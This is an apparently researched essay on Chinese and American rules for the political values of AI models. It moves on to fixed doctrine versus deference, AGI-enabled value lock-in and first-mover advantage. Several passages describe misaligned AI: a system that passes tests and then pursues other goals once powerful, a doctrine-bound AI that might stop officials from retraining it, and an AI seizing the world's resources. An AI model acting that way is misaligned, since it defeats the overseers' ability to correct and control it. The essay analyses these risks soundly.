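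If the underlying model was the same each time, the new instructions caused these changes, which makes this much better evidence of steering than a comparison of two releases. It also suggests that a system prompt is a crude tool, since the company's owner wanted a shift to the right and got a partial shift to the left as well. Brookings had a similar result. Grok had moved to the right on one quiz since earlier testing, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

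Later changes to Grok may have gone deeper. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using conversations about abortion with liberal and conservative users. Grok 3 adapted its stance to both groups, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. The audit can't establish whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of other training, and xAI has withdrawn the older model, so nobody can test it again.

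### Whether the federal directives have changed any model

There appears to be no causal evidence that the federal directives have changed any model's politics. The closest to a before-and-after test is the Brookings study, which compared chatbots in late 2025 with results that the researcher David Rozado published in 2024. Apart from Grok, mainstream chatbots had not become meaningfully more conservative. But the study came only months after the July 2025 executive order, so it could have missed changes that take a full round of training. It also tried each quiz question only three times, so it would miss small shifts.

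Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused quiz questions far more often than its predecessor. The July order came early enough that it could have contributed to this change, but Anthropic says it has trained Claude to avoid taking sides since early 2024, and it has published bias assessments since February 2025. OpenAI describes its October 2025 test as the result of months of work. It released GPT-5 in August, too soon for the order to have influenced its training much. Neither company's post mentions the order. The companies may still have wanted to reassure the administration, but wanting to keep customers of both parties would explain the posts equally well.

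Grok's changes are also weak evidence that the directives had an effect, because Musk was already adjusting the model before Trump signed the order. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok 4's system prompt, which allows the model to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions. The order uses similar words, but xAI had its own reasons for steering Grok.

The Washington Post's figures don't show a large effect either. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese developer presumably has no federal contracts to protect. This is only one comparison, and tests of public chatbots would not detect the effect of a system prompt written for federal customers.

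The vagueness of the directives may be part of the reason. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said GSA's softer clause reflected how "unworkable" the neutrality requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

Researchers could still look for an effect by repeating the user ratings published in May 2025, before the order, with current models. This would show whether Americans now perceive less slant. To separate the order's influence from everything else that changed, researchers would also need the developers' training records or a comparison between the federal and public versions of the same model.

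## Fixed doctrine and deference to the party that interprets it

A vague rule gives power to whoever interprets it. A state that requires an AI to uphold "democracy" or avoid "ideological dogmas" might want the AI to uphold a fixed doctrine, whose content is settled. Or it might want the AI to defer to an interpretive authority, upholding whatever a named body says the values mean at the time.

An AI trained to believe the Chinese Communist Party's current doctrine and an AI trained to accept whatever the Party decides would usually give the same answers. If the Party holds that some past campaign was a success, both will call it a success. Their answers would differ only once the Party changed its verdict, so a survey of chatbot answers can't distinguish them. A tester would have to show the model a convincing announcement of a new official line and see whether its answers changed to match.

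### Obeying because of the source

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. Most theorists think that a legitimate practical authority's directives bind people because of their source, whatever they require. If the state sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to obey it because the state set it, and they would have the same duty if the state had chosen 60.

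The philosopher Joseph Raz added that a directive takes some of a person's own reasons out of consideration. An employee whose manager tells her to file reports by date shouldn't file them by subject just because she thinks that would be more efficient. The manager's authority may not cover an order to do something dangerous or immoral, though. Raz thought that states claim far more authority than managers do, since a state treats its laws as overriding every other reason unless the laws themselves make an exception.

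Raz also proposed a test of when deference is justified. Normally, people should accept an authority if following it would help them act on the reasons they already have more successfully than relying on their own judgement would. An AI built simply to defer wouldn't apply this test. It would follow the Party even when it could tell that the Party had judged badly.

An AI that obeys a body also has to know which statements carry that body's authority. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", which officials use to identify what counts as law. British judges, for example, treat what Parliament enacts as law. This rule exists because officials share the practice of following it, and no higher statute requires them to. An AI that deferred to the Party would need a similar rule for identifying the Party's positions, which might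 be based on the general secretary's speeches, the votes of the Central Committee or the front page of the *People's Daily*.

A fixed doctrine would still need interpretation, because it would eventually have to cover cases that nobody had foreseen. An AI that didn't ask the Party how to apply the doctrine would have to decide for itself, and the state would have given up its role as interpreter to the AI.

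### Why the Chinese list allows both readings

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures names the core socialist values without defining them, and the measures never mention the Party. Taken alone, Article 4 imposes a fixed doctrine. *The Core Socialist Values*, a paper in *Critical Asian Studies*, points out that many of the terms also appear in Western liberal thought. Someone with only the list might read "freedom" and "rule of law" in their liberal sense and conclude that the government violates both when it jails a journalist for her reporting.

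The Party rejects that reading. In April 2013 its General Office circulated a notice on ideology, known from ChinaFile's *Document 9*, a translation of a leaked copy. The notice accuses believers in universal values of distorting the Party's own promotion of democracy, freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, which are five of the twelve core values. It warns that they aim to replace the core values of socialism with those of the West. It also tells members to stay united with the Central Committee in thought, political stance and action.

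ChinaFile was confident that Document 9 was genuine but unsure whether it represented the views of the whole leadership or of one faction. But the position has lasted. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* describes a February 2023 notice in which the General Office told legal theorists and teachers to resist Western views of constitutional government, the separation of powers and judicial independence.

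Official texts also make the Party's leadership part of what the values mean. In a white paper on democracy, China's State Council Information Office (2021) called that leadership the "fundamental guarantee" of democracy in China. The country has eight smaller parties, which accept the Communist Party's leadership, and no opposition parties. On the rule of law, Xi Jinping said in November 2020 that governing by the constitution means firmly following the Party's leadership (China Daily, 2020). According to Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019), earlier leaders controlled the legal system in practice but mostly kept the Party formally separate from it, whereas Xi has been writing the Party's leadership into law.

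An AI that learned these official meanings as fixed doctrine would learn that the values require people to follow the Party, so a content mandate can also require deference.

Some Party texts instead favor fixed rules or limits on power over deference to leaders. In December 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who was then becoming China's most powerful leader, called for democracy to be written into law so that it wouldn't change whenever the leaders changed or altered their views. A Party text published by China Daily (2023) quotes his call for a stronger legal system, then tells members that governing by law will strengthen the Party's leadership. The 2021 white paper proposes judging a political system by whether the public can express its demands without hindrance and whether power is effectively restrained. A reader could apply those standards to the Party itself. Chinese campaigners have applied the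 constitution to the Party in a similar way, and the 2013 notice condemns them for it.

In practice, China's AI rules work mainly through deference to the party, and most of that deference comes from companies rather than their models. Company staff update the keywords and test questions as policy changes, but a model's parameters don't change until someone retrains it. A downloaded copy will keep repeating the official line from when it was trained, even if Beijing has since abandoned that line.

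### How the Party reversed itself after Mao

Mao Zedong died in September 1976. His chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had the most prominent radicals of the Cultural Revolution arrested a month later but didn't repudiate Mao's policies. On 7 February 1977 the Party's main newspapers published an editorial promising to uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and to follow whatever instructions he had given. Critics called this the "Two Whatevers".

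The slogan endorsed Mao's decisions because they were his, but Mao could no longer decide anything, so deferring to him had come to mean following a fixed doctrine. The slogan also suited Hua, whose claim to lead rested on Mao's choice of him.

On 11 May 1978 the newspaper *Guangming Daily* published an article arguing that practice is the only test of truth, which meant that Mao's instructions could be wrong. Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher at Nanjing University, had written the first draft, and Hu Yaobang, an ally of Deng Xiaoping, approved the final version. Deng's side won the long argument that followed, and in December the Central Committee turned the Party's attention to economic modernisation.

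In June 1981, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution that condemned the Cultural Revolution and held Mao chiefly responsible for it, but judged that his achievements outweighed his mistakes. The resolution also kept Mao Zedong Thought as a guiding doctrine by treating it as the Party's collective wisdom, from which Mao himself had strayed in his later years. An instruction to "uphold Mao Zedong Thought" would therefore have required very different things in 1975 and 1982.

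An AI that held the doctrine of 1975 would have kept opposing market reforms after the Party adopted them. An AI that deferred to the Party would have accepted the reforms once they were adopted, but it might also have prevented their adoption. Hua was still chairman in May 1978, and senior officials on his side attacked the article on practice. If the AI had controlled the presses and followed the chairman, it would presumably have blocked the article. If it had followed the Central Committee and allowed argument until the Committee ruled, the article could have appeared. How easily a doctrine can change depends on which body the AI defers to and on whether people may disagree before that body decides.

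### The Ethnic Unity Law

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect in mid-2026. According to Oliver Lopez, a student of international relations writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the law requires schools to use Mandarin as the basic language of instruction and bars parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Article 31 requires companies that run online services to delete information that undermines ethnic unity, keep a record of it and report it to the authorities.

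Even before the new law, as Lopez points out, rules that took effect in March 2020 required platforms to police content that undermines ethnic unity. The new law changes the official account of what unity requires. A chatbot that recommended teaching school subjects in Kazakh could once have cited China's law on regional autonomy, which called for teaching in minority languages where possible. An official might now class the same answer as a threat to unity, although the wording of Article 4 of the Interim Measures has not changed.

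Models may be slow to reflect such a change. Lopez found that the ones he tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. China has banned online incitement of ethnic hatred since 2017, so these models did not yet comply with the old rule, let alone the new one. His test was a small one for an essay, but it suggests that a government can redefine a word faster than its developers can train the new meaning into a model, especially in languages with little training text.

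### Four cases for two AIs

An AI that ran much of a country's administration, including its election offices and police files, could be a doctrine AI, which upholds the twelve values as the Party explained them in 2026, or a deferential AI, which upholds whatever the Party's Central Committee says they mean. This comparison assumes that each does exactly what its developers intended, so misalignment plays no part.

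Suppose that in 2050 the Party decides that democracy requires opposition parties. An AI committed to the fixed doctrine would consider this a distortion of democracy and refuse to register any. Officials would have to retrain it, and a sufficiently powerful AI might stop them. An AI that defers to the Party would register the new parties right away, but it would comply just as readily if the Party decided to repeat the Cultural Revolution.

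**Two factions claim to be the Party.** After a leader dies, rival groups each claim to be the lawful Central Committee and issue contradictory orders. The doctrine AI backs the group whose programme is closer to the doctrine of 2026, or neither if both have strayed too far. The deferential AI has to apply its rule of recognition. Among people, such a rule depends on officials agreeing about it, but the AI would apply whatever test its developers had given it, such as a formal vote or a valid digital signature, even when officials disagreed. An engineer's choice from years earlier could therefore decide who governs, and a small group that stole the signing key might win. If the AI stopped work until the dispute was over, it would help whichever group already controlled the army.

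**The leaders adopt the AI's advice.** The Party's leaders get used to asking the AI what the values should mean, and they announce much of what it recommends. An AI with a fixed doctrine always recommends that doctrine. An AI that defers to the Party has nobody to defer to when the leaders ask it for advice, so it starts from the current line and fills the gaps with whatever leanings it picked up in training.

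A toy calculation shows how the results differ. Suppose the official line sits on a scale from 0 to 100, and the leaders move it halfway towards the AI's advice each year. If the doctrine AI always recommends 50 and the line starts at 90, the line falls to 70 after one year, 60 after two and about 51 after five. Now suppose the deferential AI always recommends two points above the current line. The line rises by one point a year, and the AI bases its next recommendation on the new line. After 30 years the line has moved 30 points, because the AI has no fixed position that would bring it back.

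The deferential AI obeys the Party perfectly, while the Party does little more than turn the AI's own suggestions into orders. Raz's justification for authority no longer applies in this loop, because the AI gains nothing from following a body that has stopped judging for itself. The leaders could break the loop by taking advice from people who don't rely on the AI.

**The Party orders what the written values forbid.** Leaders tell the AI to invent evidence against a man it knows to be innocent, although the written values include justice and the rule of law. An AI trained to defer to the Party complies if the Central Committee declares that his conviction serves justice. The response of an AI trained on fixed doctrine depends on how its developers taught it to understand those values. If it learned the ordinary meaning of "justice", it refuses. If it learned the official meanings, it would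 face a conflict, because the Party claims leadership over the law but also promises to act within it.

The developers could limit the deferential AI's deference, making it more like the employee's deference to her manager. The AI might accept interpretations that the Central Committee had published but refuse private orders that contradicted them. Leaders would then have to change the doctrine openly before acting against it. Any such limit is itself fixed doctrine, so a real system would probably combine the two designs.

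### Who decides in the American case

The American directives also name values, truth and neutrality, and leave the budget office and individual agencies to interpret them. GSA's March 2026 draft clause was an especially clear demand for deference, because it would have committed contractors to budget-office directives that nobody had yet written. In the draft, GSA also wanted contractors to check their systems' outputs against "verified factual sources", but it didn't specify who would verify those sources.

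By June, according to Crowell & Moring, GSA had kept its ban on dogmas but removed diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of one. That left contractors with even less text to rely on and more reason to guess what officials thought.

A demand for "any lawful" use involves a different kind of deference. The official using the model decides the purpose, regardless of the developer's view. The use must be lawful, but the official and the government's lawyers will usually be the first to decide whether it is, and a court might not rule for months. The narrower June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and work defined in each contract.

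The four cases apply to the United States too. The federal government's position on equity reversed when the presidency changed hands in January 2025. A model that deferred to the president would have reversed its position that week, while a model trained on the fixed doctrine of 2024 would have kept looking for unequal effects on racial groups.

A disputed election could create a conflict over who speaks for the government, and so could an agency that ignored a court order. American officials broadly agree that court orders bind agencies, but developers would have to build that rule into a model that defers to the government. Advice could become circular if agencies used one model to decide whether another model's answers contained dogma. An official might also order a model to leave true but embarrassing figures out of a public report. A model committed to truth would object, while one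 that served any lawful purpose would comply unless the omission broke a law.

The largest difference from China is that others can overrule the American officials who interpret the doctrine. Judges have ruled both for and against the government in its dispute with Anthropic, so the Pentagon doesn't have final authority over its own powers. Xi has rejected judicial independence for China, according to The Diplomat's *Xi* (2019). American voters can also replace the president, and with him the officials who decide what counts as dogma.

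A vendor accused of bias can also dispute the accusation. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft would have required GSA to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding and allow time for a remedy before ending a contract for bias and billing the vendor for removing the system. Federal contractors can appeal such decisions to a court or an independent board, and a developer can refuse to sell to the government.

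These protections have weaknesses. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did in the Anthropic case. Courts are also slow, and an AI could act on thousands of cases before anyone reached a courtroom. If the AI obeyed its users but ignored judges, a favourable ruling would achieve little.

### What each kind would freeze

It might not be possible to make either arrangement permanent. If a fixed doctrine did become permanent, it would preserve its writers' beliefs, including mistakes they hadn't noticed. If China's leaders had made their doctrine permanent in 1975, the country might still be living under the economic policies of the Cultural Revolution. A fixed doctrine can also protect people, since a permanent ban on torture would bind future leaders who wanted to lift it.

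Permanent deference would fix who interprets the doctrine but allow the doctrine itself to change. Reforms like those of 1978 would still be possible if the recognised body wanted them. People outside that body could change the doctrine only by persuading its members, and could never replace the body. How bad this would be depends on who can join the body and who can remove its members. Deferring to a committee that chose its own successors would preserve that committee's rule, while deferring to elected officials and the courts that check them would preserve a procedure through which citizens could keep changing their minds.

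China's current arrangements are closer to rule by such a committee. If they became permanent, the Party would keep its right to define the core socialist values. The values might keep their names for centuries but come to mean things that today's Party would reject.

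## The argument from a national rule to permanent values

For a national rule on AI to end in permanent political values, four things have to be true:

1. The rule affects the AI system that ends up with decisive power.
2. That system has the values the state meant it to have.
3. An institution run by such a system can preserve those values indefinitely.
4. The people in charge decide to preserve them.

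The state's values would apply worldwide only if it also gained power over other countries. Without that power, it might still make them permanent at home.

### Whether the rule affects the decisive system

Neither government's rules cover a model used only inside the company that built it, and a company might use the first superintelligence for months on its own research before selling it. A security agency might also build one for its own use, outside the public services and federal purchases that the rules cover.

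The rules also check things that matter little for permanence.

| | China's rules | American directives | What would matter for permanent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Services for the public | Language models that agencies buy | Systems that run the army, the police and AI research |
| What officials or companies check | Training data and answers | Vendors' documents and disputed answers | What the system does over long tasks, especially when it could get away with disobedience |
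| Control over changes | The company must correct violations | The vendor must correct violations or risk its contract | Who can change the system's goals, and who can overrule that person |

The rules could still have an indirect effect, most likely through a shared base model. Training is expensive, so a company may build its internal research system from the same model that it prepares for the public. A Chinese company that follows the national standard trains the political requirement into that model, and the research system would inherit it. The company could instead use a copy saved before the political training, and it might want to, because a model that refuses harmless requests is less useful for research. But even that copy would have been trained on text that the company had filtered to pass the assessment. The rules may also influence models in other countries, if developers there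 train on examples that Chinese models generated.

Staff habits could have a similar effect. People who have spent years writing political test questions and labelling answers would probably reuse their guidelines and datasets for an internal system, because creating new ones takes time. This is a guess about how offices work. Even if it is right, staff who are good at making a model give acceptable answers have had no practice at making it act on a doctrine.

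A third possibility is that later laws will cover more systems. Chinese regulators have already extended the core-values requirement from one kind of AI service to the next, and a rule for internal or government systems would continue that pattern. American policy shows no such pattern, because it reversed when a new president took office.

China's leaders could also act more directly by taking control of the laboratory and ordering its engineers to train in whatever values the leadership chose. They wouldn't need the Interim Measures to do this, so even if the Party's values became permanent, the rule might have contributed very little.

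### Whether the system would have the intended values

Even a government with full control of the laboratory would need engineers who could give the system the goals the government wanted. Nobody knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. A misaligned system might give the approved answers in every test, then pursue something else once it had enough power. In that case, the values of the government that wrote the rule would not last, whether that government was in Beijing or Washington.

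Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect people could solve this problem with enough time and effort. Developers could build AI systems without the competing desires most people have, such as the desire for status or survival. They could test copies in simulated crises, and perhaps inspect a system's internal computations to see what it was planning.

They also argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly simple version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough. A government that already dominated could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The system's values would only have to be close to the intended ones. For example, an AI built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every flagrant one.

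A government can use slow methods safely only after it has won. While it is still competing, it has to keep up with rivals who may be less careful, and the system it builds in that hurry is the one that would gain power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think failure is much more likely to come from running out of time than from the problem being impossible to solve.

Misalignment can also be partial. A system told to maintain social harmony might measure harmony by the number of complaints and stop people from complaining. One told never to favour a political party might refuse to certify any election, since every result favours some party. Neutrality is an especially poor goal for a system that governs, because it doesn't determine how to divide a budget. Developers would have to add other aims, and those would determine most of the system's decisions.

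The philosopher William MacAskill thinks human choices about values will matter a great deal despite the risk of misalignment. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and someone who thinks alignment is very hard could reasonably attribute most of the reduction to extinction or takeover instead.

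### Whether an institution could preserve its values

Permanence requires far more stability than any past government has had. An institution with a 1% chance of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to average about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could reach that level, because they could preserve information, carry out their founders' intentions and prevent disruption.

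A written constitution preserves only a small part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later officials could ask it about situations the founders never imagined.

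Computers can store such a mind very reliably by correcting errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and accept what most of them contain. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular binary digit wrong before the next check. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, and about 1 in 100,000 with five. These figures hold only if errors are independent, so the institution should keep its copies far enough apart that a single earthquake can't destroy them all.

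Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's values from changing through use. A governing AI has to learn about the world, and if its values are mixed in with everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could shift them. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it only the information the decision requires and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could regularly reset systems that do routine work to a tested state, and have less-informed copies supervise the ones that need to keep learning.

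The last requirement is to prevent disruption. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would seldom threaten it. They cite an estimate that the risk of nature destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 this century. An AI civilisation with nuclear power could also survive a dust cloud that killed the world's crops. Human opponents would have little leverage, since strikes and mutinies would achieve nothing if loyal AI systems did every essential job.

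The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think is probably similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times the world's economic output. But computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the bill to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, because it might be enough to prevent people from building very destructive weapons or founding independent settlements in space.

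Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that an institution's intentions would be carried out faithfully, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could let nothing change. Their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity, because one hack could do more damage in a world with a single centre of power.

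### Objections about power, drift and shared mistakes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main claim is that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and arm it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that assuming such an agreement is close to assuming world peace. He also thinks that MacAskill, who relies on their argument, gives technology too much weight and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and keep different values alive.

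A dominant institution could also arise without agreement, if one country won a war or a technological race. Schliesser's objection is still a good one against treating the claim as a forecast, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman show what might be feasible once an institution dominates, and reaching that position remains just as difficult.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change. Software doesn't age either, yet it changes and decays. Hanson also doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning couldn't affect.

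Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument doesn't depend on a separate module, since they designed the resets and supervision for systems that lack one. They also point out that people's values change partly because of hunger, ageing and social pressure, none of which an AI needs to experience. Firms and nations have no comparable way to bring back an unaltered founder. But resets become harder to use as time passes. A copy made in 2040 would need a very long briefing before it could rule on a dispute in 2400, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling. Briefing several copies differently would help only if the people or systems writing the briefings didn't share the same slant.

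Mistakes that every copy makes are harder to prevent, because a majority vote among the copies can catch random errors but not ones they all share. Suppose an institution exists to uphold the rule of law, and one of its systems produces a flawed argument that secret trials are consistent with the rule of law. All the copies accept the argument because they have the same weakness in their reasoning. The institution would then abandon its founders' values, and its systems would still judge that it was following them.

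An institution could guard against this by forbidding its systems to reason about ethics at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an extremely cautious institution might halt philosophy, or even technological progress, to avoid questions its original values couldn't settle, but they hope few would choose to. A ban would be difficult to write because new technology keeps raising ethical questions. An institution that halted technology might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. A ban would also leave the founders' existing mistakes uncorrected. MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that making today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

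Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider it possible that if an institution let its AI systems think freely about ethics, they would all reach similar conclusions, whatever views they started with. If so, a national doctrine could last only in an institution that refused to examine it.

### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend the third premise against the objection that no government has lasted anything like a million years. They argue that governments have fallen for reasons that might not apply after AGI. They give four such reasons, without claiming that the list is complete.

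| Cause | Past example | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed the official ideology | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power could outmatch any faction that a new technology favoured, and major inventions might eventually run out |
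| Internal revolt | Soldiers launched a coup or let one succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and police |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before they would have died of old age, while the few who die in office are replaced by successors with different ideas.

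Foreign countries can influence a regime by example as well as by invasion. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Seeing this wouldn't change an AI's fixed goal, but it might change the minds of the people who control the AI. A government that wanted permanence would therefore have to rely on its AI systems even when its own officials had doubts.

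### A one-party state and a constitutional democracy

China's reforms after Mao depended on his death and on the defeat of his chosen successor, and AI could have interfered with both. A convincing AI imitation of Mao could have kept issuing instructions for his successor's side to follow, and it might have condemned market reforms. MacAskill similarly imagines Stalin copying himself in the 1950s until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him. He thinks such a regime could continue indefinitely without outside interference.

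MacAskill also thinks a future dictatorship might need little repression, because most of its inhabitants would probably be AI systems, whose designers could make them sincerely support the regime. A one-party state that did this would remove the usual causes of revolt. Its leaders could still fight over who gives the AI its orders, and such struggles among leaders have changed the direction of many one-party states.

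A constitutional democracy could use the same technology to protect its elections. MacAskill describes an AGI whose only goal is to enforce a constitution, with control over any military and police systems that might violate it. Officials would periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions hadn't drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Such an AGI could stop a president from cancelling an election. But Madison and Hamilton helped write a constitution that protected slavery, so a democracy would do better to preserve the procedure for amendments than its founders' opinions.

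Even then, a democracy would have conflicting aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution might want to keep its power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If people freely came to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. A one-party state can influence beliefs without violating its own principles, but a democracy that did so would no longer be very democratic.

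Longer lives would create a further problem for democracies, whose policies change partly because younger voters replace older ones. If nobody died of old age, the same people might keep winning every vote, and the country's values might hardly change even if its elections were honest. For these reasons, the third premise is more plausible for a one-party state that wants to preserve its rule than for a democracy that wants to preserve open debate.

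### Whether those in power would choose permanence

Rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people from 1209 to 1229. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every god except Aten. Traditional worship gradually returned after his death, and Egyptians demolished many of his monuments.

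These cases show that some rulers want to eliminate opposition, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise. It isn't clear that these rulers would also have bound themselves and all their successors forever. MacAskill chose rulers who carried out purges, so his list leaves out governments that tolerated dissent or stepped down after losing an election. It also includes rulers whose efforts cancelled each other out. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass.

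MacAskill has a better argument, which doesn't require anyone to plan to rule forever. He imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It can make their power permanent only if the risk of losing it keeps falling. With a 10% risk in every period, they would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and their chances would keep shrinking after that. If the risk began at 10% but halved each period, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

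Leaders would have selfish reasons to begin this process. AGI could cause so much upheaval that they would need new controls just to stay safe for a normal lifetime. If they could expect to live for centuries, they would also gain more from staying in power. And they might think it reckless to leave the future open, because a group they hated could take over.

The strongest reason for doubt is that most of today's governments don't aspire to keep society as it is forever. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in *Weak point in “most important century”*, noting that elected officials see their job as improving people's lives. But he worries that later governments would also have to refrain from making society permanent, when one that wants to may need only a few years. If each new government had a 1% chance of choosing permanence, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 69 governments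 would choose it.

That calculation is alarming, but it doesn't support the argument about today's rules. The 69th government would preserve its own values, which might have little in common with the core socialist values or the American principles of 2025. Rulers who want to keep power also have a reason to avoid a fixed doctrine, which would limit what they could do.

Later bargaining could also replace a state's original values. Countries with powerful AI might prefer a deal to a war, and MacAskill thinks they could make the deal binding by building their military and police systems to obey it, provided that each side could inspect the other's systems. A treaty that left domestic affairs alone could help each government keep its doctrine at home. If the treaty covered political rights, both sides would probably have to compromise, and the values made permanent would differ from those in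 either country's chatbot rules.

The fourth premise is fairly plausible for a ruling group, because rulers are tempted to keep power, but less plausible for the doctrine the group starts with. MacAskill's most hopeful example is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for more than 250 years. He thinks that if the United States reached superintelligence first and built AI institutions on those values, the founders would have influenced the very long-term future. But Americans have amended their constitution many times and fought a civil war over what it allowed.

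### The weakest premise

The first premise is the weakest. A laboratory could build the decisive system without following either country's rules, and the indirect routes would probably pass on habits of speech more reliably than goals.

The argument is more convincing if it starts with a government that controls the laboratory instead of a national rule. Such a government could choose the system's goals directly, and the second premise would then be the weakest, because the government's engineers might not be able to build what it ordered. The first premise would also become stronger if a state extended its political tests to the models that laboratories use internally, or began to train AI agents to act on its doctrine.

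## Whether the first country to superintelligence would decide for the rest

A country could use superintelligence to choose political values for the rest of the world only if building it first gave that country a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that being first could provide one.

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. With a similar gap in AI, the leader would finish a takeoff of a few weeks long before the second country began its own, but a 20-year takeoff would overlap with the second country's for most of its length.

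To decide for the rest, the first country to superintelligence would need a long enough lead, its AI would have to pull further ahead, and better AI would have to bring military or economic power. Its rivals would also have to fail to copy, steal or sabotage what it had built, and it would have to control its AI. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument so that the AI itself could take over the world's resources. A government would share in that power only if the AI obeyed it.

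### How a small lead can become a large one

Suppose two blocs of countries have economies of size 1 and 0.8. If both grow 10% a year, the larger economy will still be 1.25 times the size of the smaller one after a century.

The outcome is different if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is dx/dt = a·x², where x is the size of the economy, dx/dt is the rate at which it expands, and a is a constant, here 0.1 a year. The leader starts out growing 10% a year and the rival 8%, and the difference widens as they expand. An economy that starts at size x₀ has this size after t years:

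x(t) = x₀ / (1 − a·x₀·t)

After 9 years, the leader's size is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the rival's is 0.8/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.9, so the ratio is 3.5. After 9.9 years, the sizes are 100 and about 3.8, and the ratio is about 26. If percentage growth instead slows as an economy gets larger, as with dx/dt = a·√x, the ratio gradually falls toward 1.

| Years | Ratio if growth slows (a·√x) | Ratio if growth is steady (a·x) | Ratio if growth speeds up (a·x²) |
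|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 26 |

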